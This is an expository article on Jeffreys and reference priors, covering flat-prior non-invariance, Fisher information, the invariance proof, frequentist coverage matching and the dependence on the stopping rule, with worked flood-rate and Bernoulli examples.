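# Jeffreys priors and reference priors: invariant rules for representing ignorance, and their use in AI forecasting

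## Why a flat prior depends on the scale it is flat on

Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution, so every analysis needs a starting distribution, called a prior, before any data come in. Analysts derive a Jeffreys prior by formula from a model of the data, without using anyone's opinion about the answer. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and astronomer, published the formula in 1946. Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo introduced in 1979 and later developed with James Berger, use the same model but a different method, and in simple problems the two usually agree. Analysts use these priors when they know very little beforehand, or when they want to keep what they know out of the result. Forecasters of advanced AI often know very little because a system that has never existed has no past arrivals to count.

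A flat prior, the older and more obvious choice, spreads probability evenly over the possible values. But people can express the same unknown on different scales, such as speed or travel time, and a prior that is flat on one scale is uneven on the other.

### Floods at an unknown rate

Suppose that floods on a river arrive at random, at a constant average rate $\lambda$. This rate is the parameter, a fixed but unknown number. Hydrologists are sure only that it lies between 0.01 and 1 per year. They could equally well use the mean waiting time $\tau = 1/\lambda$, which then lies between 1 and 100 years. Rate and waiting time are two parameterizations of the same problem, meaning two choices of the quantity that labels the possibilities.

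To learn about $\lambda$, the hydrologists decide to watch the river until the next flood and write down the wait, $t$ years. They now need a sampling model, meaning the probability distribution of the data for each possible value of the parameter, including the rule for when observation stops. For a constant rate this is the exponential distribution, with density $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. Say the flood comes after exactly 10 years. Put $t = 10$ into the model, let $\lambda$ vary, and the result, $\lambda e^{-10\lambda}$, is the likelihood. It measures how well each candidate rate fits the wait that occurred, and it peaks at $\lambda = 0.1$. The prior $p(\lambda)$ is the distribution over rates before the observation and the posterior $p(\lambda \mid t)$ is the distribution after it. Bayes's theorem connects them:

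$$p(\lambda \mid t) \;\propto\; p(\lambda)\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$$

The likelihood of a hypothesis does not depend on which parameter describes it. A rate of 0.1 per year and a mean wait of 10 years are the same hypothesis, so they have the same likelihood. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), a course for particle physicists, emphasizes this point. Any dependence on the choice of parameter must therefore come from the prior.

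The probability, before any data, that the mean wait is under 10 years depends on the scale on which the prior is flat. A mean wait under 10 years is the same event as a rate above 0.1. With a prior flat in the rate, its probability is the share of the rate's range that lies above 0.1, which is $0.9/0.99$, or 91%. With a prior flat in the waiting time, it is $9/99$, or 9%. With a prior flat in the logarithm of either, it is 50%, because 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale and the two logarithms differ only in sign. A wider range increases the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities. If the hydrologists allow mean waits of up to 1,000 years, the three figures become 90%, just under 1%, and 33%.

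The change-of-variables formula for densities accounts for the gap. A density is probability per unit of some scale. A short interval of waits and the matching interval of rates contain the same possibilities, so they have to hold the same probability, $p_\tau(\tau)\,|d\tau| = p_\lambda(\lambda)\,|d\lambda|$, and therefore

$$p_\tau(\tau) = p_\lambda(\lambda)\left|\frac{d\lambda}{d\tau}\right|$$

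Since $\lambda = 1/\tau$, the conversion factor is $1/\tau^2$. The flat density $1/0.99$ over rates becomes $1/(0.99\,\tau^2)$ over waits, which differs from a density flat in $\tau$ because it is 10,000 times as high at one year as at a hundred. Mean waits between 1 and 2 years correspond to rates from 0.5 to 1, about half of the range, while mean waits between 50 and 100 years correspond only to rates from 0.01 to 0.02. Integrating the converted density from 1 to 10 years gives 91% again, as it must.

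Data shrink the disagreement, though slowly at first. The table shows the probability, under each prior, that the mean wait is less than 10 years, before any flood and after one, ten and a hundred waits that average 10 years.

| Prior flat in | No data | 1 wait | 10 waits | 100 waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 91% | 74% | 58% | 53% |
| Logarithm of either | 50% | 41% | 46% | 49% |
| Waiting time | 9% | 12% | 33% | 45% |

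Jeffreys remarked in *Theory of Probability* (first published in 1939) that any ordinary change of prior makes about as much difference as one extra observation. For floods the correspondence is exact. Going from a prior flat in the logarithm of the rate $\lambda$ to one flat in $\lambda$ itself multiplies the posterior by $\lambda$, which is also the factor that one more flood would contribute if it arrived with no wait. A hydrologist with a century of records can ignore this difference, but someone with one data point or none can't.

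### Two meanings of invariance

The conversion bends a flat line into a steep curve, but it doesn't cause the trouble, because it changes no probability. Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, illustrated this with runners. Anyone who knows the distribution of times over 100 yards can derive the distribution of velocities, which has a different shape. The median runner is the same in both, but the mean time does not correspond to the mean velocity. With floods and a prior flat in the rate, the median rate is 0.505 per year and the median of the mean wait is its reciprocal, 1.98 years. The average of the mean wait is 4.65 years, which is consistent with these figures even though it is not the reciprocal of the average rate.

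"Invariance" can mean two things, and discussions of priors get muddled when the two are confused. First, a density may keep its shape when the scale changes. The density proportional to $1/\lambda$ does this, since converting it to waiting times gives a density proportional to $1/\tau$. Second, a rule that takes a parameterization and returns a prior density may give answers that agree after conversion. The hydrologists can apply the rule to the rate and convert the result to waiting times, or apply it to the waiting time directly. If both routes give the same density, whatever its shape, the rule is invariant. *Bayesian Computation in Astronomy* (2023) uses the word in this second sense, requiring only that the change-of-variables formula relate the densities on the two scales. The rule "be flat" fails this requirement, since one route gives 91% and the other 9%.

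Jeffreys argued in *Theory of Probability* that when several sets of parameters describe a law equally well, the prior should come from a rule that gives "the same results whichever set we choose".

Using a prior of the same shape on every scale solves only part of the problem. The rule "for any positive quantity, use a prior proportional to one over that quantity" gives a 50% probability of a mean wait under 10 years, whether it is applied to the rate, the waiting time or the square of either. But the chance of at least one flood in a given year, $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, is also a positive quantity, running here from about 1% to 63%. Applying the rule to that chance lowers the answer to 46%. The answer stays the same under powers and reciprocals but can change under other conversions.

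Analysts can also reach agreement by decreeing a scale. The rule "be flat in the rate, then convert" gives every hydrologist 91%, but they still have to justify choosing the rate. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* shows that this problem is hard to avoid, because every continuous prior is flat on some scale, namely its own cumulative probability. Choosing a prior is therefore the same decision as choosing the scale on which to be flat. Jeffreys needed a way to make that decision without asking the analyst for a preferred scale, and he eventually took the scale from the sampling model.

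### From Bayes to Jeffreys

The flat prior goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose essay Richard Price published posthumously in 1763. Bayes considered an event with an unknown probability $p$ in each trial, and recommended a flat prior over $p$. According to *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, by Berger, Bernardo and Sun, he argued that before $n$ trials every possible number of successes should be equally probable, and showed that a flat prior over $p$ achieves this. The argument concerns a count, which an observer can see, and it gives the same distribution whether we express the unknown as $p$, as odds or in any other way. *Fisher, Bayes, and Predictive Inference* (2022) reports that nearly all of Bayes's readers missed this step, which left them with no good reason for a flat prior over $p$.

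Pierre-Simon Laplace made the flat prior a general method, assigning a constant density to every unknown parameter. According to Berger and colleagues, he held that one should first choose a parameterization in which the different values are equally likely. The procedure is invariant if people agree on that parameterization, but it doesn't help them choose one when they disagree. Augustus De Morgan later named the method "inverse probability", because it involves reasoning backwards from data to model, and it was arguably the dominant form of statistical inference until the 1920s.

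The German physiologist Johannes von Kries raised the objection about scales in 1886, using the example of a substance's density and its reciprocal, the specific volume. John Maynard Keynes took up the example in *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921. Suppose we know only that the specific volume lies between 1 and 3. The principle of indifference, Keynes's name for the rule that alternatives are equally probable when there is no known reason to prefer one, gives a 50% probability that the volume is below 2. But the same principle can be applied to the density, which must lie between 1/3 and 1. A volume below 2 means a density above 1/2, and the probability of that is 75%.

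Keynes also considered a solution that A. Nitsche had proposed in 1892, which was to count the smallest physically distinguishable intervals in the range and treat them as equally probable. Keynes allowed that this might conceivably be the right calculation, but he doubted that it was more than another system of measurement, as conventional as volume or density. He also objected that the principle of indifference does not unambiguously determine the right procedure, whatever that may be.

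The attack that did the most damage came from the statistician R. A. Fisher. Fisher (1922), in *Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, called Bayes's postulate "extremely arbitrary" and went back to Bayes's own problem to show why. Replace $p$ by an angle $\theta$ with $\sin\theta = 2p - 1$. The angle labels the possibilities as well as $p$ does, and for some purposes better. A prior flat in $\theta$ becomes, on the scale of $p$,

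$$p(p) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which piles up near 0 and 1. It gives a probability of about 20% to values of $p$ below 0.1, where Bayes's prior gives 10%.

How much this matters in practice again depends on the data. In an example from Berger and colleagues with five successes in thirty trials, the posterior mean of $p$ is 0.188 with the prior flat in $p$ and 0.177 with the prior flat in Fisher's angle. A prior flat in the logarithm of the odds, a third common scale that appears in Wolpert's lecture notes *Statistical Inference*, gives 0.167. These means differ by much less than the posterior standard error of about 0.07. Berger and colleagues call the dependence unappealing, which seems about right for thirty trials but too mild for three, where the choice of scale affects the estimate more.

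Fisher's remedy was to do without the prior. He kept the likelihood, whose peak falls on the same hypothesis on any scale, and denied that a sample alone could give the probability that $p$ lies between two named values. In the flood example, after one wait of 10 years, the likelihood is highest for a mean wait of 10 years. But it can't supply a probability that the mean wait is under 10, because a likelihood is not a probability density and can't be integrated over a range of mean waits to give one. Anyone who has to act on such a probability still needs a prior.

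In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys argued that critics had wrongly treated flatness as an essential part of Laplace's theory. When they noticed that flat priors conflict, they therefore dismissed all of inverse probability as nonsense. His first repair was for quantities that can take any positive value, such as the standard error of a set of measurements. He made the prior proportional to one over the quantity, which makes it flat in the logarithm, as in the flood example. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, report that his chief justification was that the rule gives consistent priors whether it is applied to a quantity or to a power of it, such as the standard deviation or its square. The rule also resolves von Kries's example, since specific weight and specific volume are reciprocals, but it doesn't resolve Fisher's example of the angle.

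Jeffreys (1946) introduced the general rule in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*. The rule builds the prior from the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring values of the parameter, so it somewhat resembles Nitsche's use of distinguishable intervals. Kass and Wasserman note that priors made by this rule convert into one another by the change-of-variables formula, but that other rules have the same property. In the preface to the second edition of his book, Jeffreys (1948) wrote that he was not satisfied that his was "the only such rule or even the best one", but that he thought the attempt was worth pursuing.

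## Jeffreys's rule and the proof that it is invariant

Jeffreys's rule gives higher prior density to parameter values that data would better distinguish from nearby values. Analysts can calculate how well data would distinguish these values before observing any, because the measure is an average over all the data the model could produce.

### Fisher information

The sampling model is $f(x \mid \theta)$, where $x$ is the data and $\theta$ the parameter. The log-likelihood is $\log f(x \mid \theta)$ as a function of $\theta$, with $x$ held fixed. Its slope, which statisticians call the score, is positive where a slightly larger $\theta$ would fit the data better and negative where it would fit them worse.

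If a flood comes after a wait of $t$ years, the log-likelihood of the flood rate $\lambda$ is $\log\lambda - \lambda t$, and its slope is $1/\lambda - t$. A wait shorter than the mean wait $1/\lambda$ gives a positive slope, so it is evidence for a higher rate. If $\lambda$ is the true rate, waits average $1/\lambda$, so the slope averages zero. The slope also averages zero at the true parameter value in other well-behaved models. The total probability $\int f(x \mid \theta)\,dx$ equals 1 for every $\theta$, so its derivative, which equals the average slope, is zero.

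Since the average is always zero, the slope's spread carries the information. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, taken over data that come from the model with parameter $\theta$:

$$I(\theta) = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f(x \mid \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

For one flood this is the variance of the wait, which is $I(\lambda) = 1/\lambda^2$. Information from independent observations adds up, so $n$ waits give $n/\lambda^2$.

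Differentiating the total probability a second time gives an equivalent formula, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

$$I(\theta) = -E\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log f(x \mid \theta)\right]$$

When the information is high, the log-likelihood typically curves sharply around its peak, so the data rule out values a short distance away. When it is low, the distribution of the data changes only slowly as the parameter moves (*Entropy and Diversity*, 2020). In a large sample of $n$ observations, the standard error of the best-fitting value is about $1/\sqrt{nI(\theta)}$, where $I(\theta)$ is the information in one observation.

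Both formulas need a regular model, roughly one that is smooth in $\theta$ and in which the range of possible data does not depend on $\theta$. Berger and colleagues give an example of a model that is not regular, in which $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown upper limit $\theta$. The log-likelihood is $-\log\theta$ for every $\theta$ above $x$, so its slope is always $-1/\theta$ and cannot average zero. The curvature formula gives $-1/\theta^2$, a negative amount of information, and Jeffreys's rule does not apply.

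### The rule and the proof

The general rule that Jeffreys published in 1946 is

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \sqrt{I(\theta)}$$

Constant factors make no difference, so the prior can be calculated for one observation, whatever the sample size. For several parameters, $I$ becomes a matrix and its determinant replaces $I(\theta)$. *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026) applies this form of the rule to coefficients in a model of how galaxies cluster, but warns that the determinant can be numerically unstable when there are many parameters. In some models the prior is improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite. For floods the prior is proportional to $1/\lambda$, and the hydrologists avoid an infinite total by restricting the mean wait to between 1 and 100 years.

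The proof of invariance takes a few lines of calculus, which Duke University's *The Jeffreys Prior* sets out for students. Let $\varphi = g(\theta)$ be another label for the same distributions, where $g$ is smooth and one-to-one. Write $h(x \mid \varphi)$ for the model in the new labels, so that $f(x \mid \theta) = h(x \mid g(\theta))$. By the chain rule, the two slopes differ by a factor of $g'(\theta)$:

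$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f(x \mid \theta) = g'(\theta)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\varphi}\log h(x \mid \varphi)$$

Now square both sides and average over the data. The factor $g'(\theta)$ does not depend on the data, so it comes out of the average:

$$I_\theta(\theta) = g'(\theta)^2\, I_\varphi(\varphi)$$

Take square roots and rearrange, using the fact that $1/g'(\theta)$ is $d\theta/d\varphi$:

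$$\sqrt{I_\varphi(\varphi)} = \sqrt{I_\theta(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

The left side is the prior the rule gives when applied directly to $\varphi$. The right side is the prior the rule gives for $\theta$, converted to $\varphi$ by the change-of-variables formula. The two sides are equal, so the rule is invariant.

Invariance depends on both the square root and the averaging in Jeffreys's rule. A change of label multiplies the information by the square of the derivative but a density by only the derivative, so a prior proportional to $I(\theta)$ itself would not convert correctly. For a single data set, the change also adds $g''(\theta)$ times the slope of the log-likelihood to its curvature, and this extra term disappears only on average.

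The chance $q = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$ of at least one flood in a given year is a good test, because the older recipe of using one over any positive quantity failed for it. In terms of $q$ the slope is $(1/\lambda - t)/(1-q)$, where $\lambda = -\log(1-q)$. Its root mean square, and therefore the prior, is proportional to $1/[\lambda(1-q)]$. Converting the prior $1/\lambda$ from rates to yearly chances multiplies it by $d\lambda/dq = 1/(1-q)$, which gives the same density. The hydrologists now get a 50% probability of a mean wait under 10 years whether they start from the rate, the waiting time or the yearly chance.

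### Priors for four kinds of unknown

**A probability.** A single trial succeeds ($x = 1$) with probability $p$ and otherwise fails ($x = 0$). Statisticians call this a Bernoulli trial. The log-likelihood is $x\log p + (1-x)\log(1-p)$, and its slope simplifies to

$$\frac{x - p}{p(1-p)}$$

The variance of $x$ is $p(1-p)$, so the average squared slope is $I(p) = 1/[p(1-p)]$ and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Fisher obtained the same density from a prior flat in an angle, which he had chosen for his argument against Bayes.

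If $\psi = \arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which runs from 0 to $\pi/2$, then $p = \sin^2\psi$ and $dp/d\psi = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The information about $\psi$ is $I(p)\,(dp/d\psi)^2 = 4$ for every $\psi$, so the Jeffreys prior is flat in $\psi$. Fisher's angle is $2\psi - \pi/2$, the same scale stretched and shifted.

After $x$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior mean of $p$ is $(x+1)/(n+2)$ under the flat prior and $(x+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$ under the Jeffreys prior. The flat prior acts like one extra success and one extra failure, and the Jeffreys prior acts like half of each. For five successes in thirty trials, these formulas give $6/32 = 0.188$ and $5.5/31 = 0.177$. Berger and colleagues report the same means, although their chapter misprints the denominators as $n+1$ and $n+\tfrac12$. The choice of prior matters more when the event has not yet happened. With no successes in thirty trials, the means are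 0.031 and 0.016, which differ by a factor of almost two.

**A mean count.** If events arrive independently at a constant rate, the count $x$ over a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta$. The log-likelihood is $x\log\theta - \theta$ plus a term without $\theta$, and its slope is $x/\theta - 1$. The count has variance $\theta$, so the slope has variance $I(\theta) = \theta/\theta^2 = 1/\theta$. The prior is therefore proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}$, which makes it flat in $\sqrt\theta$. Worked solutions from the University of Bath reach the same prior through the curvature formula.

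**A location.** A location parameter shifts the whole distribution of the data without changing its shape, so $f(x \mid \theta) = h(x - \theta)$. An example is the mean of a set of measurements whose error has a known distribution. The slope depends only on the error $x - \theta$, which has the same distribution wherever the mean lies, so the information is constant and the prior is flat. Kass and Wasserman give another argument for this prior that does not use Fisher information. If one statistician records $x$ and a colleague records $x + a$, where $a$ is a fixed number, they face formally identical problems and should use the same prior for their respective means. A prior that stays the same under every shift has to be flat.

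A **scale parameter** stretches the distribution, so the density has the form $f(x \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{\theta}\,g(x/\theta)$. Examples are the mean of a waiting time and the standard deviation of measurements with a known mean. If $x$ is positive, taking logarithms turns stretching into shifting, so $\log\theta$ is a location parameter for $\log x$. The Jeffreys prior for $\log\theta$ is therefore flat, which makes the prior for $\theta$ proportional to $1/\theta$. The prior is the same when $x$ can be negative.

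| Unknown | Fisher information | Jeffreys prior proportional to | Scale on which it is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $p$ | $1/[p(1-p)]$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
| Mean count $\theta$ | $1/\theta$ | $1/\sqrt\theta$ | $\sqrt\theta$ |
| Location $\theta$ | constant | constant | $\theta$ |
| Scale $\theta$ | constant$/\theta^2$ | $1/\theta$ | $\log\theta$ |

Jeffreys's earlier recipe for positive quantities is a special case of this rule. A mean count must also be positive, but it gets a different prior because the rule depends on how the parameter enters the model.

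Invariance alone can't justify choosing these priors. The proof still works if we multiply $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$ by anything that depends on the distribution and not on its label, such as the variance of the data. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, describes a less contrived invariant alternative, the prior that in large samples maximizes a chi-square measure of the distance between prior and posterior. For a Bernoulli probability, this prior is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{-3/4}$, which puts even more weight near 0 and 1 than Jeffreys's does. With five successes in thirty trials, its posterior mean is 0.172. There are two main arguments, other than invariance, for using the square root of the information.

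### Equal mass for equal steps

One argument is geometric. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours the true value $\theta$ over a nearby value $\theta + \delta$. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about $\tfrac12 I(\theta)\,\delta^2$ for small $\delta$, as the web tutorial *Fisher Information* derives. The linear term vanishes because the slope of the log-likelihood at $\theta$ averages zero.

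With $n$ observations the evidence grows to about $\tfrac12 nI(\theta)\,\delta^2$. For it to reach any fixed threshold, $\delta$ must be some multiple of $1/\sqrt{nI(\theta)}$, and this sets the size of the smallest step that the data can reliably detect. The number of such steps between two values $a$ and $b$ is then proportional to

$$\int_a^b \sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

which is also the mass that the Jeffreys prior puts between them. Relabelling the parameter can't change how many steps lie between two distributions, so invariance is no longer a surprise.

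In 100 trials with success probability $p$, moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the expected number of successes from 50 to 60, and the standard deviation is about 5. Moving $p$ from 0.01 to 0.04 raises the expected number from 1 to 4, and the standard deviation is between 1 and 2. Both increases are about two standard deviations, so the Jeffreys prior gives each interval about 6.4% of its mass, whereas the flat prior gives them 10% and 3%.

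For a probability $p$, the Jeffreys prior can be pictured exactly. The points with coordinates $\sqrt{1-p}$ and $\sqrt p$ make up a quarter of a circle of radius 1, because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. The distance along the arc from the point for $p = 0$ is $\arcsin\sqrt p$, and the Jeffreys prior spreads its mass evenly along the arc. The squared straight-line distance between two points is the Hellinger distance between the two distributions. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys arrived at $I(\theta)$ as the approximate form of the Hellinger distance and of a symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence when two distributions are close together. His book does not connect $I(\theta)$ with the curvature of the likelihood or with the power of data to discriminate, and at that point gives no reason for the prior except invariance.

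Later authors gave the rule an interpretation. For each distribution, *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics* considers the region of surrounding distributions that a given number of observations can barely tell apart from it. The paper assumes that every such region should get the same prior mass, and derives the Jeffreys prior by letting the regions shrink. This is roughly what Nitsche proposed in 1892, with a precise definition of "distinguishable" added.

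Keynes's doubt about Nitsche still applies. Giving equal mass to equal steps is an assumption, and logic does not require a person who knows nothing about a river to make it. Kass and Wasserman also point out that the same construction can produce a different prior if it uses a different measure of discrepancy between distributions. The geometric argument does at least replace an arbitrary choice of label with a choice that people can discuss in terms of what the data would show.

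### Agreement with confidence limits

The other argument concerns how often statements based on the posterior are right. Suppose hydrologists use their posterior to find an upper limit that the flood rate has a 95% probability of lying below. The values below the limit form a one-sided credible interval. Now imagine many data sets from that river, all generated with the same true rate, and a limit calculated from each. The coverage is the share of these limits that lie above the true rate. Frequentist statisticians define probability as long-run frequency and assign none to a fixed rate. They want the coverage to be 95% whatever the true rate is. A limit with that property is a confidence limit.

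For waits between floods, the coverage is easy to calculate and does not depend on the true rate if the priors extend over all positive rates.

| Prior | Coverage of a 95% upper limit, 10 waits | 100 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in the rate | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Jeffreys | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Flat in the waiting time | 91.0% | 93.9% |

If the hydrologist uses a prior flat in the waiting time, the 95% limits calculated from ten waits are wrong 9% of the time. A prior flat in the rate gives limits that are too cautious. With the Jeffreys prior, the limits are wrong exactly 5% of the time, as claimed.

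Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, proved a more general version. In regular models with one parameter, almost any smooth prior gives coverage that differs from the stated probability by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. With the Jeffreys prior the gap is of order $1/n$. Four times as much data would typically halve the gap for other priors, but cut it to a quarter for the Jeffreys prior. No other prior does this. To remove the larger error, a prior has to satisfy

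$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\frac{p(\theta)}{\sqrt{I(\theta)}}\right) = 0$$

for every $\theta$, and so it has to be a constant multiple of $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$.

Ghosh gives an informal reason. Suppose the data are normally distributed with an unknown mean and a known spread. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal curve centred on the sample average, with the same width as the distribution of sample averages around the true mean. The probability that the true mean lies less than a given distance above the average is therefore the same whether one treats the mean or the average as uncertain, so matching is exact. In other regular models, one can relabel the parameter so that its information is constant. The best-fitting value then has an approximately normal distribution with the same spread whatever the parameter's true value, as in the normal case, so a flat prior on the new scale matches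 approximately. Converted back to $\theta$, that prior is $\sqrt{I(\theta)}$.

This result separates Jeffreys's rule from the many other invariant rules by a standard that people who reject priors can accept. An analyst who applies the rule in many regular one-parameter problems, and states a 95% upper limit each time, will be right close to 95% of the time if the samples are reasonably large, whatever the true values are. The guarantee covers only statements made after seeing data, so it doesn't support the 50% probability that the hydrologists assign, before observing any floods, to a mean wait under 10 years.

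Welch and Peers did not regard their result as an argument for Bayesian inference. They insisted that their weights were not prior probabilities, and described their solutions as Bayesian "mathematically, although not logically". Jeffreys noticed that his methods often agreed with Fisher's in problems with normal data, but according to Kass and Wasserman, he did not use frequentist coverage to justify a particular prior. Other Bayesians, including Berger and Bernardo, have used coverage to choose between candidate priors.

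The match is exact for location parameters and for parameters that become location parameters after relabelling. The flood rate is an example, because changing its logarithm only shifts the distribution of the logarithm of the wait. In general, the match holds only to first order. Welch and Peers showed that it extends to the next order only if the skewness of the slope is the same at every $\theta$. Ghosh gives an example where this condition fails, the correlation between two normal variables with known means and variances. No prior achieves the closer match in that case.

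*Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that counts of successes need more care because they take only whole-number values. Thirty trials can produce 31 different counts, so there are only 31 possible upper limits. Under the Jeffreys prior, the lowest 95% limit, for no successes at all, is about 0.0615. If the true probability is just below that figure, every possible limit exceeds it and coverage is 100%. If the true probability is just above, the limit is too low whenever there are no successes, and coverage drops to about 85%. Coverage averages exactly 95% if the true probability is drawn from the Jeffreys prior. This is no reason to prefer the Jeffreys prior, because the same is true of any prior with finite total mass when the true probability is drawn from that prior.

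## How the rule depends on the experiment, and whether it expresses ignorance

Jeffreys's rule assigns the same probabilities when a parameter is relabelled, but it can assign different ones when the plan for collecting data changes, even if both plans produce the same record. This is because the rule uses the Fisher information, which is an average over all the data an experiment could produce, including outcomes that never happened.

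### Three successes in twelve trials

Suppose an investigator runs independent trials, each with the same unknown probability $p$ of success, and gets nine failures and three successes, the last success coming on the twelfth trial. She could have gotten this same list of results whether she planned to run exactly twelve trials or to stop at the third success.

Say she fixed the number of trials. The number of successes then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of three is $220\,p^3(1-p)^9$, because three successes can fall among twelve trials in 220 ways. Twelve Bernoulli trials carry twelve times the information of one, so the Jeffreys prior is still proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. Multiplying it by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to

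$$p^{5/2}(1-p)^{17/2}$$

A Beta($a$, $b$) distribution has density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$ and mean $a/(a+b)$. This posterior is Beta(3.5, 9.5), so its mean is $3.5/13 = 0.269$.

Now say she planned to stop at the third success. The number of trials, $n$, is then the random quantity, and it follows a negative binomial distribution. The probability that the third success comes on trial $n$ is

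$$\binom{n-1}{2}\,p^3(1-p)^{n-3}$$

because the two earlier successes can fall anywhere in the first $n-1$ trials. The curvature of the log-likelihood, with its sign reversed, is

$$\frac{3}{p^2} + \frac{n-3}{(1-p)^2}$$

Successes come once every $1/p$ trials on average, so the expected value of $n$ is $3/p$ and the expected number of failures is $3(1-p)/p$. Substituting that for $n-3$ gives the Fisher information:

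$$I(p) = \frac{3}{p^2} + \frac{3}{p(1-p)} = \frac{3}{p^2(1-p)}$$

The Jeffreys prior is now proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$. With the same three successes and nine failures, the posterior is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^{17/2}$, which is Beta(3, 9.5), with mean $3/12.5 = 0.240$.

The same prior can be derived more quickly by multiplying the information from one trial, $1/[p(1-p)]$, by the average number of trials under this plan, $3/p$, and taking the square root. The second factor explains the difference between the priors. If $p$ is small, the investigator will probably run many trials, so her experiment would distinguish small values of $p$ much better than a fixed run of twelve. Jeffreys's rule therefore gives more weight to values near zero.

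The two means differ by about a quarter of a posterior standard deviation. The gap matters more for rare events. If the first and only success comes on the hundredth trial, the posterior mean is 0.0149 if the number of trials was fixed and 0.0100 if the plan was to stop at the first success. The same happens with a flood rate $\lambda$, because the rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$ for a count over a fixed period and $1/\lambda$ for a waiting time. If three floods occur in 30 years, the last at the end, the posterior mean rate is 0.117 per year if the hydrologists had planned to watch for 30 years and 0.100 if they had planned to watch until the third flood. In some time-series models, the prior also changes with the length of the record.

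Kass and Wasserman point out that when an investigator analyses data in stages, her posterior can depend on the order of the stages. Suppose she first runs eight trials and gets two successes, then continues until the next success, which takes four more trials. If she derives her prior from the first stage and updates on all the data, her posterior is Beta(3.5, 9.5). If she runs the stages in the opposite order, with the same results in each, she derives her prior from the stage that runs until a success, and her posterior is Beta(3, 9.5). With a fixed prior, the order of independent results makes no difference. She can avoid the conflict by deriving one prior from the whole two-stage plan, which gives a mean of about 0.26 in either order, but she then has to know the whole plan before she analyses any of the data.

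### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, two experiments whose likelihoods for the same parameter are proportional should lead to the same inferences. The investigator's two plans meet this condition, because the likelihood under one, $220\,p^3(1-p)^9$, is four times the likelihood under the other, $55\,p^3(1-p)^9$, at every value of $p$. If she had chosen her prior without regard to the plan, the factor of four would cancel when she scaled the posterior to a total of 1. Jeffreys's rule violates the principle because its prior changes with the plan.

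The intuition behind the principle is that the investigator's intentions didn't affect how the trials came out. Her intentions affect which other results she might have observed, but it's hard to see how results that didn't occur could be evidence about $p$.

Significance tests violate the principle too. If $p$ were one half, the chance of three or fewer successes in twelve trials would be 7.3%, while the chance of needing twelve or more trials to reach three successes would be 3.3%. At the usual 5% threshold, three successes in twelve trials therefore count as significant evidence against one half only if the investigator planned to stop at the third success. Bayesians have often used examples like this against frequentist statistics, so it is somewhat embarrassing for them that a Bayesian rule also violates the principle.

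A rule that matches confidence limits should be expected to depend on the experiment, because coverage refers to repetitions of that experiment. After the three floods in 30 years, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.234 per year if the period was fixed in advance and 0.210 if observation continued until the third flood. One cannot have both good coverage and indifference to stopping rules. *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012), a post on a blog about the philosophy of statistics, quotes Berger as accepting that violating the likelihood principle "is the price that has to be paid for objectivity". The post argues that frequentists expect the violation and handle it openly through the sampling distribution, whereas default Bayesians handle it by changing their priors, which makes them strictly incoherent.

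### Can a prior depend on a plan?

Many Bayesians, unlike Berger, do not accept that a prior should depend on the experiment. For a subjectivist, a prior represents what a person believes before seeing the data. Dennis Lindley, a leading British subjectivist, asked why someone's knowledge or ignorance of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it. An investigator's decision to stop at the third success does not change what she knows about $p$.

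The choice of plan may itself be informative, as Kass and Wasserman mention, but that wouldn't justify how Jeffreys's rule changes the prior. An investigator who plans to wait for three successes presumably doesn't expect to wait for years, which is a reason to reduce the weight on values of $p$ near zero, but Jeffreys's rule adds weight there.

Bernardo gave a better answer. *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997) records a long conversation in which he set out the subjectivist objection and agreed with much of it. He interprets probability as personal belief, but he doesn't claim that a prior from a formal rule describes ignorance or anyone's belief. In his view it is a positive function that produces a posterior, which answers a "what if" question: what could one conclude about this quantity from these data if one's prior knowledge let the data dominate? The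 prior that lets the data dominate depends on what the data could show, so we should expect it to change when the experiment changes.

I think this disposes of Lindley's question, but at some cost.

Bernardo said that he would not always be prepared to bet according to such posteriors, because his own beliefs might be quite different. Someone who needs a probability to act on has to ask whether the "what if" applies to them. Bernardo also defended the approach on practical grounds, since modern models can have dozens of unknowns and nobody can spell out honest beliefs about all of them jointly. His *Reference Analysis* calls that task formidable and warns that the simple flat priors people use instead often hide unwarranted assumptions.

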